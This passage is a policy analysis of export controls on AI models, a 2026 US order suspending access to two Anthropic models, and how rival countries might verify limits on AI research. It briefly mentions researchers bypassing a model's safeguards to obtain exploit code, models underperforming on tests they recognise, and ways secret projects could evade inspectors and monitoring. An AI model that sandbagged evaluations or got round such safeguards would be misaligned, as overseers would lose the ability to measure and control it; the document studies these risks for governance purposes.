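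The US rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres helps a little because it also covers some intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters may need a licence to send chips to a large data centre if they have reason to know that its customers train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. A customer could still evade the rule by concealing whom it works for.

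### Open publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Barnett thinks authorities might stop the weights from spreading further if only a limited group had received them, but that it would be very hard to confirm that no one had made another copy.

Governments would have to act before publication. Scher's list of measures includes official review of papers that report certain kinds of AI research. Reviewers would need to judge quickly whether a method mattered at the frontier, which even its authors might not know. US export rules, by contrast, exempt software that is already widely available. An American review would also leave foreign developers free to publish, so it would delay a rival only until a foreign developer found the same method.

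### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

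Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationalities that quickly, so it cut off all of them.

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. If its account is right, the order removed an ability that people could still get from other models.

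Commerce relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence for anything at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

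It is also doubtful that a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Commerce could reply that distillation turns access into a slow transfer of the model. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering source code from a compiled program, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs despite that risk.

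Four members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that the Act requires for emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked how officials distinguished these models from others with similar abilities. Legion, a legal software company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued on 23 June.

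Commerce exempted a list of trusted organisations from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Legion then dropped its case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to some future models and prompt reports of serious ways around its safeguards. During the suspension, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that no filter could fully solve the problem, because a model good at repairing code has to be good at finding flaws in it.

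The order shows how fast a government can act on a model that one company hosts. It cut off users worldwide within hours, whereas a chip export rule affects future shipments. The order would have achieved nothing if Anthropic had published the weights or a thief had copied them.

The order was also poorly suited to slowing automated research. Anthropic's American employees would not have needed a licence to keep using Mythos 5, and the company could have used the chips that had served blocked customers for research instead. To stop this, officials would have needed the power to restrict the company's internal use of the model.

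US policy on weights has since loosened. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule created an export control on model weights, but the Trump administration did not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control, according to Holland & Knight. Commerce thus gave up its standing control on weights five months after trying to control access to a model, although weights are more natural to treat as an export than access is.

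### Three legal precedents

The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A similar law for AI could in principle cover an algorithm as soon as a researcher thinks of it.

The US government tested this rule in 1979, when it won an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article was based largely on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

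Physical controls also reinforced nuclear secrecy, because someone who knew how to design a bomb still needed enriched uranium or plutonium. Using a better training method requires chips, but a large rival already has many, and the method makes each of them more useful. It would also be harder to define what must be kept secret, because a method that speeds up dangerous research may also make a translation service cheaper.

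Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if officials decide that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office can order the inventor to keep it secret for up to a year, and can renew the order. The inventor can claim compensation, which would be worth copying in any AI law because it makes officials weigh the cost of secrecy. The rest of the Act fits AI badly because it depends on patent applications, so a company can keep a method secret by not applying for a patent. Researchers can also post their methods online immediately.

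The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, is the closest precedent for the June order. In December 2013 its members agreed to control tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", which can evade a computer's defences and extract data from it. They mainly wanted to keep surveillance tools from repressive governments. But when BIS proposed a US version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a vulnerability.

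The members added exceptions for such work in 2017, and BIS issued its rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. The compute needed for a given AI capability would fall more than 5,000-fold in that time if better algorithms cut it threefold a year. China does not belong to the arrangement.

### What secrecy costs

Controls on models can hinder the people who work to make models safer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the June suspension weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Outside researchers who study deception or test safeguards often need a model's weights or details of its training. Without that access, only the developer can find its mistakes, and it has reasons not to search thoroughly.

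Limits on publication would also raise constitutional problems in the United States. A paper about an algorithm is speech, and courts are very reluctant to let officials block speech before it is published. Harvard Law Review traces the export exemption for widely available software to the same concern for free access to information.

Secrecy also concentrates power. For a few days in June, officials and Anthropic decided which organisations could use what the company described as the best hacking model in the world. If access to a model that could do AI research were restricted in the same way, the approved organisations might improve their own systems much faster than everyone else.

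Secrecy can also hide an acceleration from the public. If a company kept each new model to itself for twice as long, to stop rivals from distilling it, outsiders would fall about twice as far behind its real progress. Publishing fewer methods would make the acceleration even harder to notice.

A company could keep its methods secret and still report how fast its software improves. Rivals would still learn from the published figure that there are better methods to find, so a regulator might receive it immediately and publish it a few months later.

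Of the four channels, weights are the most worthwhile to protect. Stolen weights would give a rival a finished model, and protecting them does little harm to science if outside researchers can study the model under supervision. Restricting papers is the least worthwhile, because it would certainly harm research and free speech but might delay rivals only until a laboratory abroad had the same idea.

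## Could rival countries verify limits on AI research?

A country that restricts AI research at home gains little if a laboratory abroad carries on. Two rivals could agree to the same limits, but each would want proof that the other was keeping them. Arms inspectors have mostly looked for large objects such as missiles and reactors, whereas inspectors of AI research would have to look for people and programs testing ideas, perhaps on a few racks of chips.

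### Why a limit on training runs weakens

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. A later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also begins by limiting compute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Countries would have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Even under good conditions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster small enough to go unmonitored would be of little use for a banned run.

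Better algorithms would undo this. If they cut the compute a model needs threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after about four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in a week. At the sixtyfold rate, the highest estimate of catch-up progress, this would take little more than a year. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would have to find ever smaller clusters and eventually monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

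A sudden discovery would be worse than steady progress, because governments would have no time to adjust the limits. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would. A completely different approach might need so little compute that chip controls would no longer matter.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Governments would have to control work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across unmonitored sites, and the development of better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to monitor, and could revise those decisions later. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. That exception may be hard to apply, because a more efficient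 way to train a medical model might work just as well on a general one.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher based his June 2026 catalogue of 28 measures on this draft and grouped the measures by target. Five aim to prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Measures | Examples | A precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, short-notice inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention |
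| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, signed statements by staff, tests for unexplained gains | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, chips that run only approved models | Copy protection for digital media |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of models that can do AI research | Export controls on intrusion software |

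Governments could use challenge inspections to find covert projects. Under the draft agreement, a government that suspects a site presents its evidence to an executive council. If the council approves, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The inspectors must be acceptable to both sides, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right, but none has ever used it.

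The council would have to approve inspections by consensus, so either of its first members, the United States and China, could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence, but neither is as good as access. Twenty-four hours is also long enough to move evidence that is software, since someone could send a model's weights elsewhere within hours and car searches would not detect it.

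Whistleblowers could tell inspectors which building to search. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

The model for monitoring declared organisations is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors would follow an AI company's daily work in the same way. They would resemble the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has invited in, but would answer to the treaty authority. A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that the company is doing no banned research. This might deter a law-abiding company, but a government running a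 secret programme could easily find five people to sign.

Inspectors could also test a company's models at regular intervals. With training compute capped and research restricted, the models should stop improving, so an unexplained jump in ability would suggest that someone had found a better method. The test fails if the company hides its best model, or if the model recognises the test and underperforms.

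Countries could require declared chips to run only approved models. Inspectors would first identify models that cannot do banned research, then require proof of which model each chip was running. Neither step is reliable yet. Nobody can show that a model lacks an ability, and the proof would work in a similar way to the copy protection on films and music, which people have repeatedly broken.

Non-proliferation measures start with how a model is trained. Governments might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. These rules would not restrict capable models that already exist.

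Scher thinks governments could easily introduce whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements, but verifying what chips are doing would first take significant research. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against covert projects, and automated review of code and AI activity to work best in declared organisations.

### When a secret project no longer needs people

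Most of the measures that are ready rely on people who know about a secret project and might reveal it. Few people currently have the skills such a project would need. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 twice a year would mean 40 interviews per working day, which two large governments could manage. A secret project would have to recruit from the same small group, and colleagues would probably notice if several well-known researchers disappeared.

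Automation removes this bottleneck. In Scher's account, most AI research needs both human experts and compute until AI systems can do it well enough, and then needs only compute. The project would also need the weights of a capable model, but a government with a frontier developer in its territory could get them without spying on another country.

Suppose a government hides 1,000 chips and needs eight to run each copy of a model that can do research. If each copy serves 50 agents, the site can run 6,250 agents. Working at human speed around the clock, they would do 18,750 eight-hour workdays of research each day, nearly four times as many as the 5,000 human experts would do. If each copy serves only one agent, the total falls to 375 workdays, which is still the output of a large laboratory. Experiments would take some of the chips and reduce both figures. If the government used all the chips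 for training instead, it could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying research limits. It is unclear whether anyone would find one. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100. Technicians, guards and power engineers would still know that a secret site existed, and any of them could report it, but they might not know what its chips were doing.

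A legal ban would discourage most researchers and investors. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level, but calls this figure speculative. However, a government running its own secret project would not fear prosecution. If AI made each remaining researcher a hundred times as productive, even 1% of the people could do as much as the whole field did before.

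A small secret project would still risk exposure if it used a new algorithm to train a model on a monitored cluster, where inspectors review large training runs. It could avoid that risk if its hidden site were large enough, or the algorithm efficient enough, to train the model there.

### Losses that governments could not reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI later. He rates 15 of them by how hard they would be to reverse.

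| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued progress in algorithms; new approaches to AI or gains from more inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can keep themselves running without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training across many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
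| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; political influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

All five developments in the first row concern algorithms or models. A government can, at least in principle, find and seize smuggled chips, but it can't make a published method secret again. Barnett adds that the spread of chips might also be irreversible in practice if it goes far enough.

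He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could build a dangerous successor. Suppose a country trained such a model, regretted it and deleted every copy. It could not prove this to a rival, because training leaves copies on many chips. Even a tamper-proof log of these copies would not be proof, because the developer could have recovered the weights from the chips' physical signals, which is much easier for a developer with the machines in its own building than for an outside spy. Someone might also have taken a copy before monitoring began. Unlike a hidden missile, a single hidden copy of a model could be duplicated as many times as the country liked.

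Rivals would therefore have to monitor inference on clusters of only a few chips for as long as the model remained dangerous. The draft agreement is meant to avoid this by stopping AI development sooner. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much through inference, so inspectors could concentrate on training. AI now does much of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a treaty negotiated today would probably have to cover inference from the start. That would make it considerably harder to verify than the draft.

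Because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, Barnett concludes that governments should act early. He recommends that they locate existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, pay for better monitoring technology, require developers to report on their capabilities, and start exchanging information with rivals. The argument works well for these steps, because they cost relatively little and leave later choices open. It is a weaker case for halting research now, because the point of no return could also be far away.

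### Intrusion, abuse and political will

Scher and Barnett both work at MIRI, which favours a halt. They believe superintelligence could cause human extinction, so they accept drawbacks that others would reject. Their technical points don't depend on that belief, though, and they are open about the weaknesses of their proposals.

The measures would be very intrusive. Chinese and American officials might interview each other's researchers. A researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would accuse their government of cheating while its representative was in the room. Scher even includes lie detectors. The CIA and the National Security Agency use these on their staff, although scientists have not shown that the tests work reliably. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of 5,000 honest researchers, 250 of them would come under suspicion.

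Scher and colleagues respond to the worry that governments would abuse such powers by arguing that the current course carries a much greater risk of tyranny, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave control of it to between one and ten people. They suggest limiting the inspectors' powers and putting several countries in charge. Their reply is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that would be accepting real surveillance to prevent a danger they consider speculative.

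The draft's supporters concede that the political will does not exist today. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. Wagman (2026) also thinks, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But a pact without trust depends entirely on its inspections, and much AI research happens inside companies that guard their methods from one another and from foreign states.

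Others are more hopeful about checking chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think rivals could introduce a basic system fairly quickly and make it very reliable given enough time. So that neither bloc has to trust the other's hardware, each could design its own security processor, and every AI chip would contain both. If the two processors disagreed, the chip would lock. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of compute would go unregistered, but they expect the most powerful models to come from large clusters. That assumption becomes risky if progress is driven by better algorithms rather than more chips.

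Governments could also restrict what new chips can do. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years during which factories would make only "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, adds that the chips could be designed to run only approved models. Without that restriction, they could still run thousands of AI agents that do AI research. These agents would need other hardware, such as the chips already in use, to test new training methods, so the proposal would slow their experiments more than their reasoning.

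### Pacing instead of a halt

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for tools to pace automated AI development. Amodei took up the idea of pacing in his September essay and stressed that it does not mean halting technical progress. The last step he proposes is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard verification is.

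Barnett argues that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow AI as to halt it. He is probably right about the equipment, but how much cheating is acceptable depends on the aim. Suppose a country secretly continues research at 5% of the old pace, and the hidden project doesn't accelerate. After ten years it has gained half a year of progress on an honest rival, whether the treaty halted all declared research or cut it to half speed. A supporter of slowing AI might accept that lead in exchange for a less intrusive treaty, but someone who thinks the next half-year of progress could produce an uncontrollable system would not.

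On 30 November, OpenAI suggested a different kind of limit. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and would have to show sufficient safeguards before going further. The first limit would depend on how reliably developers can monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

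A limit on capability applies to gains from both software and chips, so a developer could not avoid it by finding a better algorithm. But if rival countries agreed to such a limit, inspectors could test only the models they knew about. They would also have to keep the test texts secret, since a developer could train a model on them to change its score.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

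The United States and China are talking, but they have not agreed on anything an inspector could check. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments decided at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety, and that former US officials welcomed the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. The first session took place in September as part of the countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

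Later that month the White House and China's State Council both announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". One government could use the channel to warn the other that its own AI agents had escaped. But the channel would probably not reveal that a country's research had become three times as fast, because research can accelerate without causing an incident.

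Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could be more useful than the incident channel. If both countries used the same tests, they could at least agree on what counts as an unexplained jump in ability.

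The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit includes this agreement, and quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

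Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The current talks could become that first stage. As a practical next step, each country could tell the other where its major AI data centres are and how capable its unreleased models have become, as Barnett recommends. Satellites could confirm many of the data centre locations. To check the models' capabilities, each government would have to let the other test its companies' unreleased models.
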